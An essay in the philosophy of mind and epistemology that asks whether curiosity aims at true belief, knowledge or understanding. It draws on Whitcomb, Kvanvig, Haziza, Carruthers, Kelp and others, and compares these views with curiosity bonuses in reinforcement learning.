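# Whether curiosity aims at knowledge, understanding or true belief, compared with the aim of model improvement

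## What it means to say that curiosity has an aim

Curiosity is the desire to find something out. Aristotle began the *Metaphysics* by saying that all human beings by nature desire to know, and philosophers and psychologists still argue over what the desire is for. Engineers use the same word for a mechanism they build into learning machines.

*Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) uses the case of a person who has promised not to open a letter to show that people can be acutely curious about things that look entirely familiar. Three days after the letter came, the envelope looks the same, but the person's wish to know what is inside has grown. Engineers also use the word "curiosity" for the behavior of a program that steers a figure through a video game. One part of the program predicts what will appear next, and the program receives a reward whenever the prediction is wrong, so over time it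 heads for places where its predictions fail.

Philosophers disagree about what would satisfy the person with the letter. Some hold that a true belief about its contents would be enough, others that it takes knowledge or understanding, and others that inquiry seeks only a better position, with no final state. The machine's reward depends on its errors, and the purpose of the reward is to make the whole system predict better. Do the person and the machine have the same aim, and does a system that predicts better thereby know or understand anything? In *Curiosity and the dynamics of optimal exploration*, Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) describe a related division in psychology between traditional theories that treat curiosity as a desire to know and newer ones that treat it as a drive to learn.

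### Four senses of "aim"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "aim", which can refer to at least four things.

One is the content of the state, meaning what it is about. For the person in the hall, this is plausibly the question of what is in the envelope. To be curious about a question, such as who won the game or why dogs bark, is to want to find out its answer. People also say that they are simply curious about dogs, but Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, argues that this amounts to being curious about some question concerning dogs. Dover (2023), however, in *Two Kinds of Curiosity*, describes a curiosity directed at an object rather than a question, and models it on erotic love in Plato's *Symposium*.

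A desire also has a satisfier, the state a person must reach for the desire to be fulfilled. The literature often compares curiosity to hunger, a comparison that comes from *Curiosity was framed* (Whitcomb, 2010). Nourishment satisfies hunger, but a pill that acts on the nervous system to produce a feeling of being nourished does not, even if the person stops looking for food. Whitcomb used the example against the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, who had held that curiosity is sated once a person is convinced they have found the truth. If curiosity resembles hunger, that conviction could end the feeling of curiosity without fulfilling the desire.

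An aim can also be a function, the effect for which evolution preserved a trait or a designer built a device. A function can be very different from the signal that serves it. In thirst, Nagel explains, neurons in the forebrain register changes in ion concentrations, but the function is to keep the fluids of the whole body in balance. Nagel proposes that in curiosity, similarly, the brain registers surprise, but the function is to speed up the growth of knowledge. This is a fairly recent theory. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, listed the biological function of curiosity among the things that remained poorly understood.

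Lastly, "aim" can mean a norm for when inquiry may properly stop. For Whitcomb, inquiry properly closes when the inquirer gets what satisfies their curiosity, much as a meal properly ends in nourishment. But closing a question by settling on an answer differs from setting it aside unanswered. Haziza discusses a case from the philosopher Jane Friedman in which knowing what is in a box would kill you at once. There, you should set the question aside, though you may be as curious as ever.

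The letter example shows how these can differ. Suppose the person's brother jokes that the envelope holds a parking fine. The person believes him and stops wondering, but the envelope actually holds a wedding invitation. The content of the curiosity was a question about the envelope and did not refer to any state of mind. If the satisfier is knowledge, or even true belief, the person never reached it, even though they stopped wondering. If Nagel is right, the function concerns what an animal comes to know over a lifetime, and it explains why people have curiosity, whatever happens with this letter. Stopping may have been reasonable, since the brother is usually right about the post. Showing what curiosity is about therefore doesn't establish what would satisfy it, nor does finding its evolutionary function establish a rule for when to stop asking.

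### Curious without the concept of knowledge

The distinction between content and satisfier matters most for an argument about infants and animals, versions of which Kvanvig gave in 2003 and Friedman in 2013. On a standard view, the content of a desire involves some concept of the thing desired. If curiosity is a desire to know, then a curious creature must have the concept of knowledge. Small children and many animals are curious but lack that concept, so curiosity is not a desire to know. The same reasoning applies to truth and to belief, so it threatens nearly every traditional account.

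The premise about animals has some support. Nagel cites a 1925 study in which rats that had gone without food for 24 hours returned to cages with fresh bedding. They explored the bedding first, ignoring food in plain view. It is hard to believe that the rats were thinking about their own knowledge. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* notes that researchers dispute whether even monkeys can represent states of mind as such. Carruthers (2024) argues in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* that anyone who defines curiosity as a desire for knowledge must either doubt that cats and rats are curious or credit them with self-awareness that we lack evidence for.

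Whitcomb accepts that creatures can be curious without these concepts but denies that much follows from this. Aristotle had no concept of H2O, but when he was thirsty he wanted H2O, because he wanted water and water is H2O. Drinking it quenched his thirst. Philosophers would say that he desired H2O *de re*, meaning under some concept or other, but not *de dicto*, meaning under the concept of H2O itself. The argument from missing concepts shows only that curiosity is not a *de dicto* desire for knowledge.

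Aristotle had at least some concept of what he wanted, but a baby may have no concept of the state that would satisfy its curiosity. Whitcomb therefore also gives up the *de re* reading and concludes that the content of curiosity is simply a question. On this view, a curious creature needs concepts only of the things its question is about. A cat curious about a box has to be able to think of the box, but not of knowing. People express a belief by asserting its content, and they similarly express curiosity by asking the question that is its content. Kvanvig's own proposal, that the curious creature wants to "ascertain" whether something is so, requires a concept that a baby also lacks.

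Later accounts move further from the view that curiosity is a desire to know. Friedman and Carruthers kept the question as the content of curiosity but dropped the claim that curiosity is a desire. *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) uses a curiosity-like motivation of this sort to explain how animals search for information. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* drops the question too. Questions still require concepts such as *where* and *what*, and a simple question has either been answered or not, whereas a young rat in a new maze loses interest gradually as it learns the layout. The motoric account needs no symbol for a question or for knowledge, because a signal of ignorance in the brain directly makes approaching and sniffing attractive, and the resulting learning is rewarding.

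The argument from missing concepts cannot decide whether true belief, knowledge or understanding satisfies curiosity, because a view about curiosity's content does not determine what satisfies it. Whitcomb and Haziza both say that knowledge satisfies curiosity, although Whitcomb takes its content to be a question and Haziza includes knowledge in the content itself. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* grants that acquiring knowledge is both the function of curiosity and what satisfies it. Carruthers agrees with Whitcomb that the content is a question, but he wrote in 2018 that curiosity ends once the creature "learns or otherwise comes to believe" an answer, which seems to allow false beliefs.

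It may not even settle the question of content. Haziza observes that we say just as readily that an infant wants to see what is under the bed, and that wanting to see is a desire about one's own mental state, so everyday descriptions support animal curiosity no more than they support animal desires to know. Haziza adds that a curious animal must somehow detect its own ignorance and act to remove it, and that this ability is enough for a desire to know, whether or not the animal has the concept of knowledge. This is a weak requirement. A thermostat detects a lack of warmth and brings warmth about, yet nobody thinks it desires warmth, so whether the animal desires to know depends largely on what else makes something an agent.

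### Belief, knowledge and understanding

The things that might satisfy curiosity need definitions, especially because the fields use the words for them differently. Some AI researchers define knowledge as information internal to an agent, which leaves out what many philosophers consider essential to knowledge.

To believe something, such as that today will be dry, is to take it to be true, whether or not it is. Belief comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. After a good forecast, someone might have a credence of 0.8 that today will be dry. If the day does stay dry, that credence was more accurate than 0.6 would have been. Accuracy is how close credences are to the truth, and a scoring rule is a formula that measures it. In *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, Beddor (2024) argues that inquiry aims at the credences with the highest epistemic value,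 not at knowledge.

A person can know something only if it is true and they are not just right by luck. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain knows that it is raining. On a dry day, nobody can know that it is raining, even if many people say it is.

A belief can be true and justified but right only by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier. For example, a traveller glances at a station clock that has always been reliable, reads ten past four, and believes that it is ten past four. The belief is true, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most philosophers deny that the traveller knows the time. One explanation is that the belief is not safe. A belief or other representation is safe if it is right and would also be right in closely similar situations. If the traveller had looked five minutes earlier, the stopped clock would have given a false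 belief, whereas a working clock would have given a correct one.

Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, not only accepting separate facts about it. Two people may both know that bread dough needs yeast, time and a warm place. If one has only memorised the recipe, while the other can tell what will happen in a cold kitchen and how much longer the dough will need, the second understands something the first does not.

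Epistemic improvement is a looser notion that covers any way of getting into a better position on a question. A doctor who narrows the possible causes of a fever from six to two has improved their position without yet knowing the cause. Someone who already knows when the train leaves and confirms it on a second timetable has arguably improved their position too.

### Reward, policy and world model

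Machine curiosity is studied mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. Nagel (2023) describes the basic loop in *Knowledge and surprise*. The program, or agent, receives an observation, such as the current picture in a video game, and performs an action, such as a step to the left, which leads to a new observation. The agent's policy sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation, and can be random at the start of training. Reward is a number that arrives among the observations, like points in a game, and the term doesn't imply pleasure. Training changes the policy so that actions that have tended to lead to reward, at once or much later, become more frequent.

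A world model is the part of a learning system that predicts what the agent will observe next. In a video game, for example, it might predict an empty corridor behind a door that opens onto a staircase. The prediction loss measures how far the prediction missed. In the simplest designs, training adjusts the world model so that the same door produces a smaller loss next time, and the loss also feeds a curiosity bonus. This bonus is added to any points the agent scores and shifts the policy towards opening unfamiliar doors. The two adjustments work against each other, since the policy leads the agent to errors and the training of the model removes them. Nagel argues that this opposition makes curiosity useful, because it speeds up learning where ordinary rewards are rare.

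Engineers sometimes base the bonus on learning progress, the fall in prediction loss that learning produces, or on how uncertain the world model is, rather than on the prediction error itself. The choice matters because learning cannot remove all of the loss. A model that has learned that a fair coin lands heads half the time will still mispredict the next toss about as often as before. The loss that remains is called irreducible uncertainty, and it exists because the outcome is random given what the model can observe.

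The four senses of "aim" don't fit this machine neatly. Its predictions have content, since they are about the next observation, but nothing in the system has to represent a question, let alone knowing the answer. In the simplest design, the system gets the bonus when a prediction fails, whereas in a person a failed prediction more often starts curiosity than satisfies it. The designers use the bonus to get wider exploration and better predictions later. The system also has no rule for when a question is closed; the bonus for a familiar door shrinks as the model learns what is behind it. On Nagel's account, animals have a similar gap between signal and purpose, because their brains detect surprise, which usually, though not always, marks a gain in knowledge. She would therefore not treat the gap as a special defect of machines.

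## The view that curiosity aims at true belief

On the simplest account, a curious person wants a true answer, and their curiosity is satisfied once they believe one. If someone wonders what is in an envelope, and it holds a wedding invitation, then believing that it does is enough to satisfy their curiosity. How they came to believe it may matter for other reasons, but not for this one.

Whitcomb quotes two epistemologists, Alvin Goldman and Richard Foley, who state roughly this view. In a 1991 book review, Goldman called curiosity "an interest in finding (and believing) truths" and offered it as the reason we seem to value true belief for itself. Foley wrote in 1987 that nearly all of us are curious about the world and "intrinsically want to have true beliefs". Whitcomb points out that neither of them argues for this. Goldman's wording also leaves some doubt about whether he meant true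 belief or knowledge. Smith (2025), in *Curiosity and Mental Search*, quotes the philosopher Alan Millar, who holds that finding out whether something is so is coming to know it. If Millar is right, "finding" a truth requires knowing it, but Goldman's addition of "(and believing)" suggests that he meant only true belief.

### Truth as the basic good of thought

Goldman's remark belongs to a larger theory of what makes beliefs good. Grimm (2008) reports in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values* that Goldman came to hold that only acquiring truth is valuable in itself from an epistemic point of view. To take this point of view is to assess a belief purely as a belief, ignoring its uses. On this theory, we value justified or rational beliefs only because justification and rationality tend to lead to the truth.

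Curiosity seems to provide a reason to think that truth has value beyond its uses, which the theory requires. Goldman's example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which fascinates people even though learning its cause would make no material difference to their lives. Grimm illustrates this way of thinking with thirst. Drinking keeps the body working, but a thirsty person seems to have a reason to drink apart from that, and a curious person seems to have the same sort of reason to learn the truth. Anyone who accepts this would expect true belief to satisfy curiosity. On this theory, what knowledge adds to true belief, such as justification, is only a means to true belief, so someone who already has the true belief doesn't need it.

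Grimm thinks the theory makes curiosity too broad. Kvanvig wrote that we have a general interest in the truth which applies by default to every particular truth, and the philosopher Michael Lynch wrote that it is good, other things being equal, to believe even the most trivial truth. But you probably have no wish to count the motes of dust on your desk or memorise the phone book of Topeka, Kansas. Kvanvig and Lynch can answer that life is short and other interests take priority. Grimm replies that if immortality would eventually make counting dust worthwhile, then immortality would be very dreary. He suggests that curiosity works more like a taste in books. He wants to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake, because it is funny and poignant, but this gives him no reason to read the small print in the Sears catalogue. Similarly, we want the truth about the topics that interest us.

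This is a good objection to a general appetite for truth, but it leaves open what satisfies curiosity once we have it. A person might be curious about very few questions and still need only a true belief about each. The objection doesn't favor knowledge either, since knowing the number of motes is as dull as truly believing it. It does make the theory of value a worse guide to curiosity, because if curiosity responded to the value of truth as such, we would presumably be curious about more questions.

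In *Curiosity and Pleasure*, Brady (2018) also says that intellectual curiosity involves a desire for truth for its own sake, but he argues that the truths need not be worth anything in themselves. He draws on the psychologist Paul Silvia, who holds that people find things interesting when they seem new or complex and also seem possible to understand. In some of the experiments Silvia describes, people found the most complex polygons the most interesting and the simplest ones the most enjoyable. Making a boring task more important does not necessarily make it more interesting.

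Brady models the value of curiosity on the value of pleasure. On one common theory, the pleasure of a warm bath consists of a sensation and a desire for it. The sensation has no special value by itself, but wanting it while having it does. Being curious whether the Paris underground is more extensive than London's could be good in a similar way, even if nothing about the answer gives anyone a reason to care. If this is right, Goldman and Foley could be correct about curiosity even if truth is not the basic good of thought. But without that theory, which made their view look natural, they would have to support it by examining curiosity itself. Brady's account doesn't help them do this, because he moves freely between wanting the truth, wanting to know and wanting to understand, and the comparison with pleasure works equally well for all three.

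### Kvanvig on perceived truth

Kvanvig looks at curiosity itself, and in particular at what ends it. Seen from the outside, he says, curiosity ends when "a perception or conviction of truth arises". That conviction is sometimes knowledge and sometimes not. The person who believed the brother's joke about a parking fine stopped wondering about the envelope, just as they would have after opening it.

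This variant requires less than Goldman's and Foley's views, since a false belief can satisfy curiosity as long as it seems true. Yet Grimm notes that Kvanvig also says the goal of curiosity is to find the truth. The two statements are compatible if a person looks for the truth and stops when they seem to have it.

Kvanvig supports his view by asking what concepts a mature science would need to describe inquiry and curiosity in as lawlike a way as the phenomena allow, and he sees no reason to think knowledge would be among them. His argument has some merit, because whether a belief is knowledge depends partly on facts the believer may be unaware of, such as whether a brother is joking. Those facts don't affect whether the person keeps wondering, so someone predicting when people will stop asking would do better to measure how convinced they are.

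Carruthers defends a similar claim about psychology in general in *Belief and Knowledge*, a post about his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*. He argues that cognitive science deals with representations, which can be correct or incorrect, and with the processes that produce them. A representation's correctness depends on how it relates to the world and is not part of the mental state itself. He concludes that knowledge is not a kind of mental state in its own right. But truth is also a relation to the world, so the same reasoning would rule out true belief as a kind of mental state. That would leave only belief, which fits Kvanvig's view but not Goldman's or Foley's.

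Whitcomb is less sure how a mature science would describe inquiry, because some work in cognitive psychology and anthropology already describes it by whether it reaches the truth. Each may be right about a different part of the science. A researcher has to mention truth to explain why a method of searching works, but may not need to mention it to predict when the searcher will give up.

An example from Friedman, which Smith discusses, also seems to favor Kvanvig's view. Emma knows that she put her keys in her tennis bag, but she can't bring it to mind and spends twenty minutes wondering where they are, even though she has a true belief about it the whole time. Kvanvig can say that nothing struck her as the answer until she remembered. Goldman and Foley would have to add that curiosity aims at a true belief that comes to mind when needed. The example is an equal problem for the view that knowledge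 satisfies curiosity, since Emma knows where her keys are while she is still wondering.

### What the pill shows

Whitcomb replied to Kvanvig with the example of a pill that makes a hungry person feel nourished without feeding them. The pill ends the urge without fulfilling the desire. A desire can also be fulfilled while the urge persists, as when someone wants a friend's plane to land safely and it does, but they hear nothing and worry for another hour.

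A referee suggested to Whitcomb that perhaps the pill does satisfy hunger. Whitcomb answered, first, that the pill does nothing for hunger's wider role in keeping a person alive and healthy. Second, if the pill satisfied hunger, hunger would have to be a desire for perceived nourishment, when it is more plausibly a desire for nourishment. The second answer more or less restates what the referee doubted, so the reply depends mostly on the first, which relies on the function of hunger.

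A desire's function is not always a good guide to its aim. A craving for sweetness probably exists because sweet foods contain energy, but an artificially sweetened drink can fully satisfy it. Anyone who thinks curiosity is more like this craving than like hunger will therefore find the pill example unpersuasive.

I think people's reactions to being corrected tell against the sweet tooth.

Someone who learns that a drink contained no sugar may not mind, but someone who learns that their brother was joking will start wondering about the envelope again and will think they had been wrong to consider the matter settled. Kvanvig can explain the renewed wondering, because the person is no longer convinced. He has more trouble explaining why they think they had been wrong, since on his account they already had everything that curiosity aims at.

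The pill therefore shows that a law about when curiosity stops would not establish what fulfils it. Whitcomb claims little more than this for the example, and Kvanvig's law could still be true. The example also does not favour knowledge over true belief. Suppose the brother had guessed correctly that the envelope held a wedding invitation, and the person had believed him. The person would have had a true belief and not just a feeling of being right, so Goldman and Foley can say that the person's curiosity was fulfilled.

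If that seems too generous, Whitcomb describes a version of the view that can explain why. On this version, true belief satisfies curiosity, but people are separately required to have good reason for what they believe. The person who trusts a guess breaks that requirement, even though they have the answer they wanted. Whitcomb rejects this version because of cases involving lottery tickets and beliefs that are right by luck, which are part of the argument that curiosity aims at knowledge.

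### Carruthers on belief and knowledge

Carruthers has described curiosity as aiming at knowledge and as aiming at belief, sometimes within a page or two. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* he writes that acquiring knowledge satisfies curiosity, and that curiosity is satisfied in the way evolution designed only when the creature comes to know a fact that answers its question. But he also writes that "belief-acquisition of the right sort" removes curiosity, rewards it and is its adaptive function, meaning the acquisition of a belief that matches or answers the question.

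Nagel considers reconciling these passages by saying that curiosity is for knowledge, but that beliefs that fall short of knowledge often satisfy us in practice. This doesn't work, because Carruthers also calls belief the adaptive function of curiosity. Nagel points out that false answers and lucky guesses match a question just as well as known answers do.

Carruthers's own example of a cat that meets a new mechanical toy illustrates her objection. Groups of neurons that represent a mouse, a ball and a piece of paper on a string all become partly active, and each prompts a different action, such as pouncing or patting. Another group signals that the thing is not known, and prompts the cat to approach carefully and investigate. The cat may stop hesitating because it learns what the toy is, or because it wrongly settles on "mouse". If the function of curiosity is only to produce a belief, curiosity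 has fulfilled it in both cases. Curiosity would then be a drive to stop hesitating, and Nagel remarks that "boldness might not be a benefit". For example, a cat would be safer staying unsure about a snake than pouncing on it confidently.

Nagel mentions a possible answer, that natural selection may already have made sniffing and handling things a good way to form accurate judgments about them. An animal that settles its questions this way will usually settle them correctly. This seems a reasonable defense of the cat, but it relies on accuracy to explain why curiosity is useful, so curiosity's function can't be belief alone.

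The objection is much weaker against Goldman and Foley, since a cat with a true belief about the toy is right as well as bold. To favor knowledge over true belief, Nagel also needs to show that animals do better with knowledge than with beliefs that happen to be true, and her case for that depends on her own theory of how curiosity speeds up learning. The objection is also about curiosity's function, so it leaves open whether a particular false belief fulfils the cat's curiosity or only ends it.

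In his more recent paper, *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers holds that curiosity's function is to produce knowledge, and that knowledge is what satisfies and ends it. He says curiosity aims at knowledge in an "anodyne sense", because the animal need not represent knowing as its goal.

In the mechanism Carruthers describes, the reward comes from a fall in a brain signal of ignorance, and a confident mistake could presumably lower that signal too. So although his account of curiosity's function now avoids Nagel's objection, his account of the mechanism still fits what Kvanvig said about when curiosity stops.

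His 2025 book affects how we should read "knowledge" here. If knowledge is not a mental state in its own right, then the knowledge that satisfies curiosity must be a true belief that came from a generally reliable process and meets any other conditions for knowledge. This is more than Goldman and Foley required. Nagel, who follows the philosopher Timothy Williamson, would still disagree, because she thinks knowledge is a mental state that a creature can have only towards truths.

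## The view that curiosity aims at knowledge

If the person with the envelope makes a lucky guess about what is inside and believes it, they have a true belief but not knowledge. Philosophers who hold that curiosity aims at knowledge think this person still lacks what they wanted. Timothy Williamson stated this view in 2000 without arguing for it, and Whitcomb argued for it in 2010. Beddor attributes the corresponding view of inquiry to many philosophers, but rejects it.

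On Whitcomb's theory, curiosity is a desire, its contents are questions, and only knowledge satisfies it. He summarizes this as "a desire at questions for knowledge". The last part combines two claims, that knowing the answer is enough to satisfy curiosity and that knowing it is necessary. Defenders of true belief can accept that knowing is enough, since anyone who knows an answer also has a true belief about it, but they deny that it is necessary.

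### Evidence from speech and habit

It is odd to say "I know that p, but I'm curious: is p the case?" Whitcomb explains the oddity with his comparison of curiosity to hunger. Something is wrong with being hungry when you are already nourished, and with wanting to find out what you already know. A referee objected that it may sound just as odd to say you have really good reason to believe something but are curious whether it is so. Whitcomb replied that this sounds fine if the speaker adds that they do not know.

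He also says that he checks his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep. He knows well before the fifth check that it is working, and he compares further checking to eating after one is full. Another referee suggested that he is no longer curious and wants reassurance or certainty. He replied that it feels like wondering, and that if someone asked whether he knew the alarm was set, he would sheepishly admit to being neurotic. This is weak evidence, because a need for reassurance could easily feel like wondering. Philosophers who think that inquiry aims at improvement also deny that double-checking what one knows is always a mistake.

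Even if both examples succeed, they support only the claim that knowledge is enough to satisfy curiosity. To argue that nothing less is enough, Whitcomb describes another habit. Late at night he usually believes that the grocery store is open, without having checked its hours. Sometimes he is right, but he never knows. If true belief satisfies curiosity, then his curiosity is satisfied on the nights when he is right, yet he seems to have settled the question too early. Whitcomb compares this to ending a meal before being nourished. The example counts against the view that true belief alone satisfies curiosity. But Whitcomb grants that the view that curiosity requires *justified* true belief can explain the example equally well, because he has no good reason to believe the store is open.

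His remaining evidence comes from science. Scientists sometimes say they believe something but do not know it, so more research is needed. If we take them at their word, research should continue until they know. Philosophers such as Mark Kaplan and John Earman hold that science is concerned only with justification and truth, and they would presumably take such remarks to be about justified belief. Whitcomb thinks scientific practice supports the literal reading. Scientists want different people to repeat an experiment in different places, and they trust a theory more when several kinds of evidence support it. Both practices tend to remove luck. He compares this to the case of a tourist who looks at a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. If the tourist inspected more buildings, they would start to doubt what they had seen, and a closer look at the real barn would then give them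 knowledge.

But repeating an experiment helps scientists detect false results as well as remove luck. When nobody else can reproduce a result, the usual worry is that it is false, and a scientist who cared only about truth would want to find that out too. We would expect scientists to repeat experiments if they wanted knowledge, but we would expect much the same if they wanted well-supported true beliefs.

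### A ticket in a lottery

A lottery provides a sharper test, because a ticket holder can have excellent evidence and a true belief without knowing. Suppose a lottery sells one million tickets and draws a single winner. You hold one ticket and are curious whether it will lose, which it will. Whitcomb argues that you should still not replace your curiosity with the belief that it will lose just because there are so many tickets. That belief would be justified and true, but you would not know that your ticket will lose.

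He does not mean that you should keep investigating, which would be foolish. You can put the question aside until the draw without settling it. Haziza similarly argues that someone whose ticket has already lost can sensibly say that they believe they lost but do not know, and are still curious.

The difficulty is not that the probability is too low. Suppose a newspaper misprints one football score in ten thousand. Most people who read last night's score there would consider the matter settled, although they are a hundred times more likely to be wrong than your ticket is to win.

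If belief, true belief, justified belief or justified true belief were enough to satisfy curiosity, your curiosity would be satisfied before the draw. The example also counts against the more careful view that true belief satisfies curiosity but a separate rule requires good reasons for belief. Your belief is true and you have very good reasons for it, so that view cannot explain what would be wrong with settling the question before the draw.

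All of this assumes that the odds justify you in believing outright that the ticket will lose. Whitcomb argues that they do, because your evidence is as strong as anyone's evidence for any scientific theory, some people's evidence justifies them in believing such theories, and equally strong evidence must justify belief in every case. An opponent could reply that the kind of evidence matters as well as its strength. Kelp (2014), in *Two for the Knowledge Goal of Inquiry*, also defends knowledge as the aim, but he counts a belief as justified only if it would be knowledge if it were true and not a Gettier case. A belief based on lottery odds is not knowledge even when it is true, and philosophers do not usually class it as a Gettier case, so it is unjustified by Kelp's definition.

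Anyone who thinks that justified true belief satisfies curiosity can adopt this definition and agree with Whitcomb about the lottery. This reply is reasonable, so the lottery case alone cannot show that curiosity requires knowledge. The argument for that claim depends on Gettier cases, where everyone agrees that the belief is justified.

### Right by luck

The traveller who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief but not knowledge. They stop wondering about the time and feel exactly as they would if the clock were working. If only knowledge satisfies curiosity, they have stopped wondering too early. That seems harsh, because they have the right answer and good reason to believe it.

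The traveller's contentment doesn't settle whether they got what they wanted, since a person can feel satisfied without getting it, as in the pill example. Conee (2016), in *Good to know*, draws the same distinction and tries to say what someone in a Gettier case lacks.

Conee uses a familiar example, in which Dilbert believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because his colleague Nogot drives one. Nogot borrowed the car from a relative, but another colleague, Havit, does own a Ford. Dilbert's belief is true and justified, but his reasons have nothing to do with the Ford that makes it true. Conee thinks that once we notice this, we see that such a belief "does not fully satisfy our interest". The word "fully" allows for the view that Dilbert has most of what he wanted.

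Whitcomb himself raises a harder case. Suppose a scientist is told that the data reports she read were correct but came from stacks in which many other reports were mistaken. No decent scientist would do a new experiment for that reason. This suggests that scientists do not care about what knowledge adds to justified true belief.

Whitcomb replies that evidence of being in a Gettier case is also evidence that one's belief is true. Nobody can lose knowledge by getting evidence that they are right, so a scientist who already knows the result has no reason to reopen the inquiry. This covers only people who already know, and the scientist may have been in a Gettier case. But the reply can be extended to her, because telling her that her reports were correct gives her a new reason to believe the result. If she has good grounds to trust us, she now knows it. Both views therefore predict that she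 will leave the inquiry closed.

We could tell her only that many of the reports in those stacks were wrong. She would probably check hers, but so would someone who cared only about truth, since the belief might be false. No version of the experiment seems able to separate a desire for knowledge from a desire for truth, because telling her that the belief is true gives her knowledge, and not telling her gives her a reason to worry about truth.

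Whitcomb compares people like the traveller, whom nobody has told anything, to a driver misled by an optical illusion. If the illusion makes a 45 mph speed limit sign appear to read 55, a driver who goes 55 breaks the limit, but excusably. Whitcomb's general principle is that if an action is proper only under some condition, it is excusable when the person is justified in believing that the condition holds. Closing a question is proper only if one knows the answer. The traveller is justified in believing that they know the time, so they close the question improperly but excusably.

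The same principle does not excuse a lottery ticket holder who has thought about it, because they know that they do not know whether the ticket will lose. This matches the common reaction that the traveller has done better than someone who settles a question by the odds. Whitcomb considers a rival view that also explains the difference, that curiosity is satisfied by a justified belief that one knows. He rejects it because it is more complicated and because it would mean that a baby without the concept of knowing could never satisfy its curiosity.

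The comparison with driving is a good defence of the view that curiosity requires knowledge, because it shows that someone can hold the view without blaming people who are misled through no fault of their own. It is less persuasive as a reason to accept the view. We know that the driver is speeding because a law sets the limit at 45, but the standard for closing a question is still in dispute, and it could be knowledge or justified true belief. A defender of justified true belief might compare the traveller to a driver who keeps to 45 because of a sign meant for another road, and who needs no excuse because, by luck, the limit on this road is also 45.

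The answer also depends on what knowledge is. In a note to *Good to know*, Conee discusses Keith Lehrer's character Mr. Truetemp, who has an accurate thermometer implanted in him without his knowledge and so forms reliably true beliefs about the temperature. Conee argues that such beliefs, even if they are safe, need not satisfy our intellectual interest any better than a lucky guess. He thinks a curious person wants evidence whose bearing on the truth they could notice if they reflected. This standard demands much more than the true belief from a reliable process that Carruthers has in mind, and it is doubtful that a cat could ever meet it. If Conee is right about people, defenders of the view must either explain how animals meet this standard or accept that something less satisfies animal curiosity.

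### Wanting to come to know

Haziza includes knowing in the content of curiosity. Haziza starts from the simple view that curiosity is any desire to know, then adds three qualifications in response to counterexamples.

People can want to know something without being curious about it, as when someone who urgently needs medicine wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open. Curiosity must therefore be an intrinsic desire to know, meaning a desire to know for the sake of knowing. A curious person may also have other reasons for wanting to know, as long as those are not the only reasons.

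Just as someone may want the job they already have, they may want to know what they already know, but they are not curious about it. Haziza therefore describes curiosity as a desire to *come* to know, to pass from ignorance to knowledge.

Haziza can use his last qualification to answer Friedman's case of the deadly box, in which someone curious about the contents may still say that they do not want to know. He compares this to wanting chocolate while wanting to avoid the calories. The desire to live overrides the desire to know without removing it. A curious person thus wants to know in some respect, but may not want to know all things considered.

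These qualifications are plausible, but the first is a problem for arguments that move between curiosity and inquiry. Much inquiry has a practical purpose, and by this definition a person who investigates only for money or safety is not curious. So even if their inquiry aims at knowledge, it doesn't follow that curiosity does.

Haziza's own argument that curiosity aims at knowledge uses phrases such as "curious to try it". One comes from a food writer who was curious to try a chocolate panna cotta, having never had one. Being curious to do something seems to involve a desire to do it, since it would be very strange to say that Ann is curious to see her brother's new apartment but has no desire to see it. The desire alone is not enough, because if Ann has seen Bob's new painting and wants to see it again only for the pleasure it gives her, we no longer say that she is curious to see it. If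 she then learns that it alludes to a famous picture, she may become curious to see it again.

Haziza concludes that a person is curious to do something when they want to know the answer to some question by doing it. This explains why "I'm curious to ask Ann for a ride home" is puzzling. The remark makes sense once we learn that the speaker wants to see how Ann will react.

Haziza then looks at which phrases can follow "curious to". We say that we are curious to know the answer or to find out who won, but not that we are curious to be sure of the answer or to guess who won, although we can want to do both. If curiosity aimed only at confident belief, "curious to be sure" should sound natural. He also notes that someone who is curious what Ann is doing must be curious to know what she is doing, but need not be curious to see it.

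This is good evidence against the view that conviction is enough. It is weaker evidence against the view that curiosity aims at true belief, because English has no everyday verb for believing truly without knowing, so we cannot test whether people would say they were curious to do it. "Curious to understand" also sounds acceptable, which gives some support to the view that curiosity aims at understanding. And the evidence concerns how people use the word "curious", so it is a better guide to what speakers take curiosity to be than to what happens in a curious animal.

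Haziza also criticises Whitcomb for treating curiosity as a desire whose content is only a question. Ann may desire to know what Bob is doing, or to see what he is doing. If the content of both desires were the question of what Bob is doing, and if content alone distinguished desires, they would be the same desire. But they are different, since knowing fulfils one and seeing fulfils the other. Whitcomb could answer that desires can also differ in what satisfies them, which is already part of his theory. Haziza says this would be an unusual view of desire, though Whitcomb openly accepts it so that his theory allows for curious babies.

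### Kelp's detectives

Kelp's argument is about inquiry rather than curiosity, and starts from projects with a goal, such as running a marathon. A runner has accomplished the project after 42.195 kilometres. If the officials mistakenly put the finish line at 43 kilometres, the runner accomplishes it 805 metres before the line without realising it. So accomplishing a project is different from believing that one has done so. Kelp adds that accomplishing a project releases a person from any promise or contract to do it.

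In Kelp's main example, a client hires a private detective for a month to find out whether someone in a certain office is a murderer. On the first day, an employee with a strong motive signs a credible confession. The detective concludes that the murderer works in the office and flies to the Caribbean for the rest of the month. The confession was false, but another person in the office did commit the murder. The detective therefore has a justified true belief, and if that were the goal of inquiry, the contract would be fulfilled. Kelp thinks the client could rightly call the detective back to work under the same contract, so the goal must be more than justified true belief.

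Hu (2023), in *A defense of the veritist account of the goal of inquiry*, defends true belief as the goal. In a later version of the case, given by Kelp, an employer hires a geologist for two weeks to find out whether a mine still contains diamonds. The geologist finds what look like diamonds and goes home, but the seller planted them, and the real diamonds are elsewhere in the mine. Hu changes the story so that the geologist finds real diamonds and the seller spreads a lie that they were planted. The geologist then knows that the mine contains diamonds, yet the employer, who has heard the lie, still seems entitled to ask for more tests. By Kelp's reasoning, knowledge would not be the goal of inquiry either.

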